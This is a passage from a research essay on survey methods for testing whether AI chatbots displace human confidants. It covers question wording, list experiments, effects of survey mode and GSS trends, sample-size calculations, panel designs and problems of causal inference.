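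The fourth design asks respondents to recall the last time they had a personal problem and list everyone and everything they consulted, in order. This distinguishes someone who asked a chatbot and then phoned a sister from someone who asked only the chatbot. The question should start from the problem, not the AI, so that people who don't use AI can answer too. The list also needs an option for people who turned to nobody.

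Researchers can learn little about one respondent from a single occasion, but thousands of occasions can describe a population if each answer is weighted by how often the respondent consults AI. Suppose 90 people consult an AI once a month and would otherwise have asked another person 40 percent of the time. Another 10 people consult it 30 times a month and would otherwise have asked someone only 10 percent of the time. If researchers asked all 100 about their last consultation and didn't weight the answers, they would estimate that 37 percent of consultations replaced a conversation with a person. But the heavy users account for 300 of the 390 consultations, so the true diversion share is (36 + 30) / 390, or about 17 percent.

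On balance, a study should keep the important matters question unchanged so that its results can be compared with past ones. To measure substitution, it should add a question about the last occasion. It can then ask what kind of help the person got, and this follow-up is much shorter than four separate name generators. The open question is best kept for a wording experiment.

### Asking what people would otherwise have done

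The substitution item used by Varadarajan and colleagues uses the vague phrase "some support". It also asks people to agree or disagree with a general statement, so they have to summarise a year of different occasions. A separate item asked the same people whether AI "supplements the support" they get from others. Those in professional care agreed with this more strongly (an average of 3.90 on a five-point scale) than those outside it (3.35), but most of those in care also agreed that AI substitutes for some support. A person can honestly agree with both statements if they are thinking of different occasions.

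Asking where people turn first is simpler, but it measures something else. 김 (2026), in *사람보다 네가 더 좋아…AI에게 속마음 털어놓는 시대*, a Korean news article, reports a poll of 1,110 young job seekers about whom they turn to first with a worry:

| First source | Share |
|---|---|
| Friend | 31% |
| Generative AI | 26% |
| Family | 18% |
| Partner | 13% |
| Mentor | 5% |
| Professional counsellor | 4% |
| Other | 3% |

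As the article pointed out, more people chose AI than chose family, and more chose AI than chose a partner. But family and partners together got 31 percent, and all the human options together got 71 percent. Listing one option for AI and five for people makes AI look more popular than its share suggests. The published answers also have no category for people who would tell nobody, and someone who goes to AI first may still talk to a friend afterward.

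A better counterfactual item refers to the last real occasion: "If you hadn't been able to use any AI chatbot that week, what would you most likely have done about this problem?" The wording covers any chatbot because many people who lost only ChatGPT would switch to Gemini, and it covers the whole week because someone who lost access for an hour might just wait.

Nobody seems to have checked answers to such a question against what people do when they have no access to AI. Errors seem likely in both directions. People asked whom they would have told will probably think of someone close, but Small, Brant and Fekete found that people often avoid confiding in those close to them. This would make the diversion share look too high. But someone who turned to AI to avoid being a burden may sincerely answer "nobody", even though they would have called a friend after three bad nights.

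The alternatives people consider also depend on their circumstances. In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 27.7 percent of participants had used AI partly because they didn't think their concern was serious enough for professional help, and 21.3 percent partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One worried that nobody would look after a husband with Alzheimer's if they had to go into hospital. A therapist may not have been the natural alternative for these people, even though they were discussing their mental health.

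Researchers could test the accuracy of the answers by asking volunteers to predict what they would do without AI, then having them give it up for two weeks and keep a diary. A long outage would be a less artificial test, if a team had already collected predictions. Until someone runs such a test, it is safer to report a range. Suppose that, of 100 people asked about their last AI consultation, 15 are sure they would have asked another person, 20 think they probably would have, 10 don't know and 55 think they wouldn't have. If the 15 and the 55 are right, the diversion share for these consultations is between 15 and 45 percent.

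### Do people hide their use of AI?

Most evidence of concealment comes from settings where using AI can break a rule. Nguyen and Goto (2024), in *Unmasking academic cheating behavior in the artificial intelligence era*, surveyed 1,386 Vietnamese undergraduates in May 2023. The estimated number who had cheated with ChatGPT was almost three times as high under an indirect method that protected individual answers as under direct questioning. The students had good reason to lie, because they received the survey through their own schools, which could expel repeat offenders.

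Ling, Kale and Imas (2026), in *Underreporting of AI use*, asked 338 university students about their own use of AI and their peers' use. According to KQED, the gap between the two was 30 percentage points, which could mean that students under-report their own use, overestimate other people's, or both. Asking about peers would probably work even less well for confiding, because people may not know that their friends confide in a chatbot. A national survey by McBain, Cantor and colleagues (2026), *AI Chatbot Use and Disclosure for Mental Health Among US Adolescents*, found that 63.3 percent of the young people who used chatbots for mental health advice had told no one.

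These young people did tell researchers what they had kept from their friends. Similarly, in *Secret Use of Large Language Model (LLM)*, 112 of 180 users told researchers they had used AI secretly. But some people won't disclose such secrets in a survey. One respondent to the Imagining the Digital Future Center scoffed at writing them down "for somebody to read on a survey".

*The Social Desirability Atlas* (Bursztyn, Haaland and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes three motives for giving respectable answers. People may fear material consequences, other people's judgment, or having to admit something that conflicts with how they see themselves. Confiding in a chatbot seldom has material consequences, so the second and third motives probably matter more. Varadarajan and colleagues found some sign of both. Women were more concerned than men that others would judge them for using AI for emotional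 support, and younger participants judged themselves more harshly than older ones.

Even modest concealment could hide displacement if the loneliest users are the most embarrassed to say they confide in AI. Suppose that 300 of 1,000 people confide in AI and have 2.5 human confidants on average, while the other 700 have 3.0. If 100 of the users deny it, and these 100 average only 1.5 confidants, the 200 who admit it average 3.0. The survey would show 3.0 confidants for users and about 2.8 for everyone else, making AI users look slightly better off.

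### How a list experiment works

Nguyen and Goto's indirect method is a list experiment. Respondents see several statements and report how many are true of them, but not which. A randomly chosen half also see the sensitive statement. Because random assignment makes the groups otherwise similar, the difference between their average counts estimates the share of people for whom the sensitive statement is true.

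Suppose that 1,000 people see four harmless statements, such as "I ate in a restaurant last week", and report 1.80 true statements on average. Another 1,000 see the same four and also "In the past month I talked to an AI chatbot about a personal problem". They report an average of 2.01. The estimated share who confided in AI is

2.01 − 1.80 = 0.21, or 21 percent.

If a third group of 1,000 answers the question directly and 14 percent say yes, it looks as if a third of users are hiding it. But the counts vary a lot between people for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. With a standard deviation of 0.95 in both groups, the standard error is

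√(0.95² / 1,000 + 0.95² / 1,000) = 0.042,

and the 95 percent interval runs from about 13 to 29 percent. The direct question has an interval of about 12 to 16 percent. The two results are therefore compatible with no concealment at all.

A list experiment needs many more respondents than a direct question to be equally precise. Sehgal, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated*, asked participants in paid online studies whether they had ever used AI to help complete one. Among the 504 who answered directly, 11.3 percent said yes, with an interval of 8.7 to 14.3. The list experiment, with 1,996 respondents, gave an estimate of 14.2 percent, with an interval of 9.7 to 18.7, so the difference could easily be chance. To match the precision of the direct question, the list experiment would have needed about 5,200 people, ten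 times as many as the direct question. This was so even though it used a more efficient version of the method, in which every respondent counted two lists and the sensitive statement appeared on one of them.

Agreement between the two methods doesn't prove that either is right. Sehgal and colleagues also examined ChatGPT histories donated by 408 weekly users and found that 68.4 percent had used it on a study at least once. Since about 63 percent of the workers in the survey population used ChatGPT weekly, that rate would mean at least 43 percent of all the workers had done so, three times the estimate from the list experiment. The donors may differ from other weekly users, and a classifier that occasionally mislabels a submission will exaggerate how many people have *ever* done something. But many workers had probably also forgotten, or didn't count looking up one answer as help. The donors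 averaged about 1,750 submissions each, and only 13.5 percent of them had used ChatGPT on at least 2 percent of their submissions. A list experiment makes it safer to admit something, but it doesn't help people remember it or agree on what counts.

Bursztyn and colleagues compared survey methods with individual records and found that list experiments sometimes fail to improve accuracy, either because people misunderstand the task or because the odd format makes the topic seem more sensitive. Sehgal and colleagues had respondents work through a practice example first. They also chose statements that few people would say were all true, since anyone who reports that all of them are true reveals their answer to the sensitive one.

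The most serious limitation of a list experiment for studying displacement is that it doesn't show which individuals use AI, so researchers can't use it to compare the confidants of users and non-users. They can use it to check the direct question, ideally in a separate sample so that it doesn't lengthen the main survey.

Letting respondents answer on a screen costs much less and removes the embarrassment of telling an interviewer, but it doesn't remove every reason to lie, since the Vietnamese students also answered online. The survey should come from an organisation with no power over respondents, promise confidentiality in plain words and avoid implying that confiding in AI is unusual. Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that forgiving wording may help people who don't want to admit something to themselves.

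### A draft module

Respondents answer these eight questions on their own, which would take most people a few minutes. The important matters question comes first so that no mention of AI can influence the answers to it.

1. **The important matters question, exactly as the GSS asks it, with one request for further names and a box for "nobody".** Keeping the wording allows comparison with earlier surveys. Adding AI here would change both the meaning of the question and the number of people respondents name.

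2. **"In the past 14 days, on how many days did you talk with another person about something personal that was on your mind? Please include calls and messages."** Conversations may decline long before a confidant disappears from the list. Mentioning calls and messages reduces doubts about what counts as talking.

3. **"Think of the last time you had a personal problem or decision and wanted help or someone to listen. Roughly when was it, and what was it about?"** Respondents choose from broad topics, such as health, money, work and relationships. A date and topic help them remember a real event, and they don't have to disclose the details. Those who can't think of one in the past six months answer the next three questions about a recent everyday decision, and researchers analyse them separately.

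4. **"Which of these did you turn to about it? Please number them in the order you used them."** The options are a partner, another relative, a friend, someone from work or school, another acquaintance, a professional, people online, a web search, an AI chatbot (such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Character.AI), something else, and nobody. Everyone sees AI as one option among many, in a random position. Numbering the sources shows whether an AI consultation came before a human conversation, after it or without one.

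5. **"What did you get from it: information, advice, comfort, practical help, or none of these?"** This refers to the AI if the respondent used one, and otherwise to the first source. Respondents can tick several answers, because one conversation often provides more than one kind of help. People who turned to nobody say what they would have wanted.

6. **"If you hadn't been able to use any AI chatbot that week, what would you most likely have done about this problem? How sure are you?"** Respondents who didn't use AI get the same question about their first source. The answers repeat the options from question 4 and add "nothing beyond what I did anyway", for people who also talked to a friend. People who turned to nobody say what they would have done if the problem had got worse, so everyone answers the same number of questions.

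7. **"Some people talk to AI chatbots about personal matters and others don't. In the past 14 days, about how many times have you done this, including when it came up while you were doing something else?"** The opening makes either answer acceptable. The last clause covers people who began with an ordinary task. The period matches question 2, and the number of times allows researchers to weight the answers to question 6.

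8. **"Here are the names you gave at the start. Is any of them an AI or anything else that isn't a person?"** This finds the AIs called Claude or Sarah without changing the first question. People who named nobody are asked to confirm it. Longer follow-up questions, including how close the respondent is to each person, can start here.

A single round of the module can't measure displacement, but it would provide a human network size that excludes chatbots and an estimate of the diversion share. A longer study could track both over time.

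### Testing the wording before fieldwork

The team should start with cognitive interviews, in which people answer the questions and explain how they understood them, much as Bailey and Marsden did with the important matters question. About 30 interviews, in two rounds with the questions revised in between, should expose the worst misunderstandings. The team should recruit companion-app users, people who use ChatGPT only for work, people who never use AI, and some older respondents. It could ask whether they counted the AI summary above their search results, whether a Replika belongs under "friend" or "AI chatbot", and how they decided what they would otherwise have done.

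Interviewers can test the wording less intrusively with invented cases. Suppose Maria asks ChatGPT to soften a message to her sister and then tells it why she is angry. The interviewer asks whether Maria should say she talked to AI about a personal matter. If half the interviewees say no, question 7 needs better wording. Varadarajan and colleagues showed participants descriptions of how people use AI and asked which parts fitted them. Participants often recognised the circumstances and the way of using AI but rejected the shame and dependence. One wrote, "I don't hate myself for needing it." A question that combined heavy use with shame would miss many of the people it was meant to find.

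A split-ballot experiment can then test the part of the wording most likely to cause trouble. A random half of a pilot sample gets the standard important matters question, and the other half gets a version that asks for "people, or anything else, such as an AI chatbot". Suppose the first half names 2.1 people on average, and the second names 1.9 people and 0.3 AIs. The total rises from 2.1 to 2.2, but the number of people falls by 0.2. Random halves should have about the same number of friends, so if the fall is larger than chance would produce, the second wording has led respondents to name fewer people. A team that gave the second version to AI users and compared the result with older surveys would mistake this wording effect for displacement.

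## Sampling, survey mode, comparison over time and sample size

Even a well-worded question gives a misleading average if the people who answer it have more friends, or spend more time online, than the people who don't answer.

### Who goes missing

Sociable people probably answer surveys more readily than isolated ones. People who volunteer or vote are more likely to take part, and people who live alone are harder to reach at home because nobody else can answer the door. An invitation that states the survey's topic can make this worse. For *Egocentric Social Network Structure, Health, and Pro-Social Behaviors*, O'Malley, Arbesman and colleagues (2012) emailed survey invitations to 6,000 members of Gallup's web panel. The email said the survey was about the people they spent their free time and had important conversations with. Just over half responded, and people who had nobody like that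 may have been less likely to respond.

Suppose that 10 percent of adults have no confidants, and that 20 percent of them answer a survey, compared with 40 percent of everyone else. Only 5.3 percent of respondents will then have no confidants. If the response rate among adults without confidants drops to 10 percent in the next survey, this share falls to 2.7 percent, and isolation seems to have halved even though 10 percent of adults still have no confidants.

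Researchers usually correct a sample by giving more weight to the kinds of people it underrepresents, such as young men or people without a degree. This helps only if isolated people differ from others in the characteristics used for weighting, because a 40-year-old graduate with no friends gets the same weight as one with many.

The way a web panel recruits its members can also bias estimates of displacement. The American polling institute PRRI based its report *Mapping Americans' Core Friendship Networks* on a 2022 survey, with 5,042 respondents from Ipsos's KnowledgePanel and another 419 from opt-in panels. Ipsos recruits KnowledgePanel from a list of all US delivery addresses, and households can't sign themselves up. Opt-in panels consist of volunteers who come across the panel online and choose to spend time on surveys, so they contain too many heavy internet users, who probably use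 AI advisors more than other people do. Weighting by age and education doesn't correct for hours spent online. If only AI advisor users lose confidants, and they make up a tenth of adults but a fifth of the panel, the estimated average displacement will be twice the true average even if every answer is accurate.

### Answers that no person wrote

Some answers in an online panel may come from AI. Sehgal and colleagues examined donated ChatGPT histories and found that many people occasionally get help with paid surveys. The histories provide little evidence about software that completes surveys unattended, because people who run such software for money are unlikely to donate their chat histories to researchers.

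Even a few automated responses could distort the results. If real people name two confidants on average and 3 percent of responses come from programs that fill in all five name boxes, the overall average rises by 0.09. If the programs instead answer "nobody" to finish sooner, it falls by 0.06. If these programs also tended to report using AI advisors, they would create a false link between AI use and isolation.

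Attention checks, such as an instruction to choose a particular answer, used to catch simple programs and careless people, but they are much less useful now that language models can follow such instructions easily. Records of how respondents submitted their answers are more promising. Pasted text, implausibly regular timing and many submissions from one device can all be warning signs, though none is proof. NORC's *What's New in 2024* describes a file of such records for the General Social Survey (GSS), which includes the time between sections of the questionnaire and each respondent's device, operating system and browser. A second interview offers another check, because most people will repeat at least some of the names they gave before, while a program won't unless its owner saved the first set of answers.

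It is easier to keep automated respondents out of a survey than to find them afterwards. An open link makes it easy for one person to enter a hundred times, but a panel can make this hard by recruiting from randomly chosen addresses and mailing each one a personal code.

A study of AI advisors should also avoid deleting every respondent whose written answers look AI-written. Some may be real respondents who asked ChatGPT to tidy up their text, and they may well be heavy users of AI. Deleting them would exclude some of the people most likely to have lost confidants. The team should flag all respondents whose answers look AI-written and publish the results with and without them.

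### How the mode changes the answers

A survey's mode is the way people answer it, such as face to face, by phone or on the web. Two modes can give different results because different people respond (a selection effect) or because the same person would answer differently (a measurement effect).

Lück, Schumann and colleagues (2026), in *How do Modes of Data Collection Affect the Measurement of Demographic Key Indicators?*, separated the two as far as they could in a 2018 experiment. They randomly assigned people aged 18 to 49 in Germany, Croatia and Portugal to either a face-to-face interview or a web questionnaire, and planned interviewer visits for those who didn't respond online. They completed 475 interviews in the first group. In the second they completed 1,165, about 93 percent of them on the web.

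Neither the face-to-face nor the web-first approach produced a clearly better sample. In Germany, people with lower education made up 38 percent of the population but only 25 percent of the face-to-face group and 17 percent of the web-first group. However, about 61 percent of the face-to-face group lived in rural areas, compared with half of both the population and the web-first group.

In all three countries, web respondents named far fewer people when asked about their social network, and they were more likely to name nobody. Adjusting for sex, age, nationality, education and region barely changed the difference, so most of it is probably a measurement effect. Lück and colleagues suspect satisficing (putting in just enough effort to give an acceptable answer). The network question was 107 words long, and respondents had to type names into an unfamiliar tool with no interviewer to encourage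 them. Some may also have worried about data protection. The important matters question also requires typing names, but it has only 39 words, so the effect might be smaller there.

The gap between two modes doesn't show which is closer to the truth. People might name someone to an interviewer to avoid seeming friendless. But some evidence suggests that many people who name nobody in a web survey do have someone. PRRI put a version of the important matters question online, and 9 percent of respondents named nobody. When asked a second time, only 39 percent of them again said they had no one, which is about 3.5 percent of the whole sample. Most of the others said they had one or two people, or a few. Asking respondents who had already named someone to add more names raised average network size only from 4.1 to 4.2. A web survey that has room for only one extra prompt should therefore give it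 to the people who named nobody.

Mode could easily create a false link between AI use and isolation. People may admit to using AI advisors more readily on a screen than to an interviewer, and people who choose the web may use AI more in any case. Suppose that 100 people answer on the web and 100 face to face, and that AI has had no effect on anyone's network:

| | Report using AI advisors | Average confidants named |
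|---|---|---|
| Web | 30 of 100 | 2.0 |
| Face to face | 20 of 100 | 2.6 |

Within each survey mode, users and non-users name the same number of confidants. But when researchers pool the two modes, users average 2.24 and non-users 2.32, because a larger share of users answered on the web, where people name fewer confidants. Similarly, if a survey series moved from interviews to the web, reported AI use would rise and the reported number of confidants would fall, even if neither had actually changed.

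### The GSS moves to the web

The GSS, the most important American series, relied on face-to-face interviews from 1972 to 2018, switched to the web in 2021 because of the pandemic, and has combined the two since 2022. In 2022 and 2024, NORC, which runs the survey, randomly offered some households the web questionnaire first and others an interview first. NORC asks researchers to warn readers that changes in the results since 2021 may reflect the new methods.

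In an article on the 2024 survey, NORC reports that both orders produce equivalent estimates. This doesn't show that people give the same answers on the web as in an interview, because both groups included web and interview respondents. Comparing everyone who answered online with everyone who spoke to an interviewer doesn't show it either, because, as NORC's *Mode Sensitivity in the 2022 GSS* explains, they are partly different kinds of people.

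*Mode Effects and Temporal Continuity in the General Social Survey* tries to allow for this by weighting each mode's respondents to the same population profile. On 70 percent of 143 attitude questions, answers given to an interviewer were closer than web answers to those from 2016 to 2018. The earlier surveys used interviewers, so this suggests that the mode itself affects answers. Answers closer to the old ones aren't necessarily more accurate, though, since some attitudes may really have changed.

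The GSS has also repeated its network question since 2010. NORC's *Quick Guide to Variables in the 2024 GSS Cross-section (Release 3a)* lists network size among the variables from a follow-on web survey, which ran from August to October 2025. No published estimate seems to have come from it yet. The new data will be valuable because they come from after the arrival of popular chatbots, but they differ from the earlier rounds in several ways:

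| Year | Fieldwork | Mode | Respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | February to April | Face to face | 1,531 people new to the GSS |
| 2004 | August to January | Mostly face to face | 1,426 people new to the GSS |
| 2010 | March to August | Mostly face to face | 1,272 people, probably in their third GSS |
| 2025 | August to October | Web | 1,065 people who had completed the 2024 GSS |

About a third of the people who completed the main 2024 survey answered in 2025, and they are probably more cooperative than most. They also seem to have faced fewer follow-up questions. The variable list includes each confidant's race, connection to the respondent and frequency of contact, but not their age, their education or whether they know the other confidants. Fewer follow-up questions should lead people to name more confidants, while answering online may lead them to name fewer, and we can't assume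 that these effects cancel out.

Even if the 2025 survey had used the same method as the 2004 survey, two samples of these sizes could reliably detect only changes of about 0.2 or more in average network size.

### Recent baselines

To detect displacement, researchers would like to know how many confidants Americans had just before AI advisors became common. Two sets of surveys asked about important matters shortly before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022, and they disagree completely:

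| Survey | Maximum names counted | Average | Named nobody |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRRI, 2013 | 7 | 3.4 | 8% |
| Lee, Lee and Hartmann, 2020 to 2022 | 5 | 1.62 to 1.68 | 13 to 16% |
| PRRI, March 2022 | 7 | 4.2 | 9% |

The different maximum explains only part of the gap. In the March 2022 survey, 29 percent of respondents named seven people and at most another 32 percent named six. If every list were cut off at five names, the average would still be at least 3.3, twice that of the other surveys. Lee, Lee and Hartmann used opt-in panels, while nearly all of the March 2022 respondents came from a randomly recruited panel. The number of name boxes on the page may also have contributed to the gap.

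A reader who compared only the first and last rows would conclude that Americans had gained almost one confidant in nine years, much of it during a pandemic, and one who read the second and third rows in reverse order could conclude that American friendship had collapsed. A 2027 survey will be informative only if it uses the same methods as one of these baselines.

Questions about close friends are no more reliable for comparisons over long periods. Fortune (2025) reports that about two in ten American adults have no close friends outside their family, compared with 3 percent in 1990. An increase that large is unlikely to be entirely an artefact, but some of it may come from a change in survey mode, since the 1990 survey could not have been conducted on the web.

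A loneliness question can't replace a count of confidants either. In *Men, Women and Social Connections*, Goddard and Parker (2025) found that American men and women were about equally likely to say they were often lonely, although women were more likely to turn to a wide network for emotional support. If AI took over some of that support, a loneliness question might not detect the change. RAND's *Social Connection in America* provides annual data on contact and loneliness. In 2026, almost 70 percent of adults got together once or twice a month or less with people they felt close to. But the published data begin in 2025, so they can't provide a baseline from before ChatGPT.

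A decline after 2022 could also continue an older trend. In Sharkey's analysis of time-use surveys, summarised on Sociological Science's *Social Isolation* page, American adults spent an hour and 39 minutes more at home on a typical day in 2022 than in 2003. AI advisors had little to do with that increase or any effect it had on friendships.

### Changing a questionnaire without breaking the series

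Researchers sometimes have good reason to change an old questionnaire, since interviews are expensive and some questions work badly. They can do so without losing the trend if they run both versions in a split-ballot experiment for one round.

Suppose that a survey used the old version in 2020, both versions in 2027 and only the new one in 2029:

| | 2020 | 2027 | 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 2.5 | 2.3 | |
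| New version | | 1.9 | 1.8 |

Comparing 2020 directly with 2029 gives a fall of 0.7 confidants. But the 2027 results show that 0.4 of this comes from the new version. The estimated real change is the sum of the changes within each version:

(2.3 − 2.5) + (1.8 − 1.9) = −0.3.

The corrected estimate is less precise because it depends on four averages instead of two, each with its own sampling error. If all four groups are the same size, the variance of the estimated change is twice as large as in a direct comparison, so each group needs twice as many people for the same precision.

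It also assumes that the difference between the versions stays at 0.4, but this may change if people get used to answering on the web or if AI changes what they regard as an important matter. Repeating the split a few years later would test this. The team should also estimate the difference separately for AI users and non-users, and for both the average and the share naming nobody. If the new version mainly leads people who have confidants to name nobody, adding 0.4 to everyone's network size would correct the average but not the number of isolated people.

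The University of Michigan Surveys of Consumers, which moved from phone to web in 2024, collected data in both modes side by side and published a comparison for each variable. The effect of the change varied by question, and the team advised users to interpret changes during the transition conservatively. A correction estimated for consumer confidence or happiness therefore can't be applied to questions about confidants.

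The GSS has no such bridge for its network question, because the 2025 follow-on was entirely on the web. NORC could still build one by asking the question in person to a random half of a future sample and on the web to the other half, with the same follow-up questions. This would link the 2025 data to later interviews, but the link to 1985 would only be approximate.

### How many people a national comparison needs

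Suppose that 10 percent of adults start using AI advisors between two surveys and that each of them loses one confidant, while nobody else's network changes. Average network size across all adults falls by 0.10. If each survey draws a new sample, the number of people needed in each is

n = 2σ²(z<sub>1</sub> + z<sub>2</sub>)² / δ².

Here δ is the change to be detected and σ is the standard deviation of network size, which measures how much it varies between people. z<sub>1</sub> is 1.96 for a two-sided 5 percent test, which gives a false alarm one time in twenty when nothing has changed. z<sub>2</sub> is 0.84 for 80 percent power, which is an 80 percent chance of detecting a real change of size δ.

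A standard deviation of 1.8 is realistic. Marsden reports that value for the number of good friends named in 1998, and the General Social Survey counts for the important matters question give about 1.7 in 1985 and 1.8 in 2004. The calculation is then

n = 2 × 1.8² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 0.10² = 5,080.

This assumes a simple random sample. Weighting and interviewer effects increase the number of people needed. The design effect was 1.4 in the 2022 PRRI survey and at least 2 for the list of friends in the 1998 GSS. With a design effect of 2, each survey needs about 10,200 people.

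It is also generous to assume that every new user loses a confidant. Because δ is squared in the formula, halving the change quadruples the sample:

| New users who lose one confidant | Fall in the national average | People per survey | With a design effect of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 0.10 | 5,080 | 10,200 |
| Half | 0.05 | 20,300 | 40,600 |
| A quarter | 0.025 | 81,300 | 163,000 |
| A tenth | 0.01 | 508,000 | 1,020,000 |

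In the last row, about 2.6 million American adults would have lost a confidant to AI advisors, assuming an adult population of roughly 260 million. A survey of half a million people would still have a one-in-five chance of failing to detect the effect.

A larger sample wouldn't remove bias. If people name 2.5 confidants on average and the share wrongly recorded as having none rises by four percentage points, the average falls by 0.10, as much as in the first row. Averages could easily differ by that much between surveys that use different modes, timing or follow-up questions. A change of 0.10 in a national average would be weak evidence of displacement even if it were statistically significant, and no change would be weak evidence against it.

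### Interviewing the same people again

A change in network size among adults who started using AI is hard to detect in the national average because the 90 percent who didn't start dilute it. If researchers interview the same people twice, they can compare how network size changed in each group.

How many people this takes depends on how stable the answers are. O’Malley and colleagues asked the same people about their networks every six months in 2009 and 2010, using two name generators that allowed up to eight names in total. Even without AI advisors, the number of people named went up 31 percent of the time, down 42 percent and stayed the same only 27 percent. In their statistical model, each additional person named in one round predicted only about 0.31 more in the next. If 0.31 is taken as a rough correlation between rounds, the variance of the change in a person's network size is

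2 × 1.8² × (1 − 0.31) = 4.47.

This gives the following totals, before any allowance for design effects or for people who drop out:

| Comparison | If every new user loses a confidant | If one in ten does |
|---|---|---|
| National average, two separate samples | 10,200 people | 1,020,000 |
| National average, same people twice | 3,500 | 351,000 |
| New users against everyone else, same people twice | 390 | 39,000 |

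Interviewing the same people twice reduces the sample needed for a national average by about two thirds. Separating new users from everyone else then reduces the sample needed by a further factor of nine. In the bottom row, only 39 of the 390 people would need to be new users.

Comparing users with non-users in a single survey could take even fewer people, because one answer varies less than the difference between two unstable answers. But the survey couldn't show whether users already had smaller networks before they started using AI, which is quite likely. Repeated interviews record each person's network beforehand, although a larger loss among new users still wouldn't prove that AI caused it.

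Panels lose participants over time. Only 56 percent of the people in the first round of O'Malley's survey answered all three rounds, which spanned about 13 months. At that rate, a study that needs 39,000 people at the end has to start with about 70,000. Those who drop out may include many who have become isolated, which would hide some of the displacement.

People who stay in a panel may learn to give shorter answers. In O'Malley's survey, someone who named eight people had to rate 28 pairs, which may be one reason lists shrank more often than they grew. A study can check for this by adding a fresh random sample in each round. If newcomers name more people than panel members with similar characteristics, at least part of the panel's decline comes from repeated interviewing or from who stayed.

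If a team keeps 5,000 people for two rounds and 500 of them start using AI advisors in between, it would have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of about 0.28 confidants between new users and everyone else. A difference of that size would arise if a little over a quarter of the new users each lost one confidant. Separate national samples would need about 65,000 people each to detect the same loss. The panel would probably still miss a loss confined to one new user in ten, so the team should also measure recent conversations, which are likely to change sooner.

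## Testing whether AI use causes the loss of human confidants

If a national panel with well-tested questions found that new users of AI advisors lost, on average, a quarter of a confidant more over a year than everyone else, AI might still not be the cause. People who take up AI advisors differ from people who don't, and some of those differences affect their friendships too.

### Why users and non-users differ anyway

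Lonely people may seek out AI. *Interaction with AI companions and psychological well-being* found that Character.AI users with smaller close networks were more likely to want companionship but didn't use chatbots more intensively overall. Researchers studying the same people can therefore find a link between AI use and isolation, or no link, depending on whether they ask about companionship or general use.

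Wang-Sun and colleagues found something similar in China. The 378 people who relied on AI most for comfort and company averaged 1.76 on support from other people, compared with 3.58 among the 154 who got little support of any kind from AI. People who used AI mainly for information and practical help averaged 3.22. Here too, people may have lacked support before they turned to AI for comfort and company.

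Other differences work in the opposite direction. Talkative people may tell a sister, a colleague and a chatbot about the same problem. A crisis, such as a divorce or a diagnosis, gives anyone more to discuss with everybody. A study published in JAMA Network Open in November 2026 found that young people who used chatbots were also more likely to talk to friends and family. That sounds reassuring, but a crisis could produce the same result even if AI were taking conversations away from people. Here is an invented population of 1,000:

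| | People | Of whom use an AI advisor | Conversations with confidants in a fortnight, if nobody had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a crisis | 200 | 100 | 6 |
| Not in a crisis | 800 | 80 | 2 |

Suppose that using AI means each user has one fewer conversation with people a fortnight. The 100 users in a crisis then have five conversations each and the other 80 have one, an average of 3.2. Non-users average 2.5. Users seem to talk to people more than non-users do, although each user talks to people less than they would have without AI.

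### What happened with the internet

Social scientists had a similar argument about the internet. In the HomeNet study, published in 1998, Robert Kraut and colleagues followed people in Pittsburgh who were new to the internet and found that those who used it more at home ended up with smaller local social circles. Surveys by Norman Nie also suggested that time online replaced time with friends and family. But Kraut's team could not reproduce its result when it studied a similar population a few years later, according to *Core Networks, Social Isolation, and New Media* (Hampton, Sessions and Her, 2011). By then, people had many more friends online, which may have made the internet more useful for keeping in touch.

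Hampton and colleagues used the important matters question to test whether internet users have fewer confidants, drawing on the 2008 telephone survey that Pew also reported on. They counted up to five names per respondent, and the average was 1.93. After adjusting for characteristics such as age and education, they found that people who had a mobile phone, used instant messaging and shared photos online named 34 percent more confidants than people who did none of these things. Frequent internet use at home or at work made no difference to the number named.

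This was good evidence against the idea that internet users were generally short of confidants. It was much weaker evidence that the technology had given them any, because people with nobody to message have little reason to use instant messaging. Studies of AI companions have the same selection problem, except that here it biased the results in the technology's favour.

The survey also checked whether internet users were leaving out close friends because they didn't count online exchanges as "discussing" things. Hampton and colleagues also asked respondents who was "especially significant" in their lives. Some 60 percent added at least one new name, but internet and phone users were no more likely to do so than anyone else. A study of AI advisors could use the same check. If new AI users start to name more people who are significant to them but with whom they discuss nothing important, they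 have probably moved some topics to AI without ending the friendships.

The HomeNet result faded, so early findings about AI may not last either. But that is a poor reason to expect AI's effects to turn out as well, because the internet of 2002 mostly connected people with each other. *Living with AI Companions* points out that an AI companion can take up someone's social attention without involving another person.

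### A year of following Character.AI users

*Living with AI Companions* surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users and reached 439 of them again about 12 months later, a much longer period than any experiment has covered so far. In the second survey, people who used chatbots more intensively spent less time with others in person, but the link was weak. Someone one standard deviation above average in intensity of chatbot use was about 0.17 standard deviations below average in time with people.

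The study measured time with people only in the second survey, so it doesn't show that anyone's time with people had fallen. Heavy users may have spent just as little time with people a year earlier. The question also covered all in-person contact, including with classmates and co-workers, so the study didn't count confidants. The cross-sectional study of Character.AI users had included a question about the size of people's close networks. Using that question in both rounds of the panel would have made the panel a real, if imperfect, test of displacement.

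Only 37 percent of the first sample returned for the second survey, largely because many people had left the platform the researchers recruited from. Those who returned had reported lower well-being and less intensive chatbot use in the first survey than those who didn't. Average agreement with a statement about belonging in one's community fell from 4.50 to 3.82 on a seven-point scale between the two surveys. The first average covers all 1,182 people and the second only the 439 who returned, so the drop may partly reflect who came back. The researchers corrected their models for measured differences between the two groups, but this can't remove differences they didn't measure.

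### Trials that gave people AI

Random assignment addresses selection by making the groups alike on average before anyone uses the AI. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the four-week trial that Shi and colleagues later drew on, and reported it in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. They asked participants to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day, and randomly assigned them to text or one of two styles of voice, and to personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics. Of the 2,539 people who enrolled, 981 finished.

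This trial came fairly close to counting confidants. It used the short Lubben scale, which asks six questions about how many relatives and friends people have regular contact with, can call on for help, and feel able to talk to about private matters. But respondents answer in bands, such as "three or four", and the researchers averaged the six answers into one score from 0 to 5. The score doesn't change if a participant goes from four friends they can confide in to three, and it falls by only 0.17 if they go from three to two.

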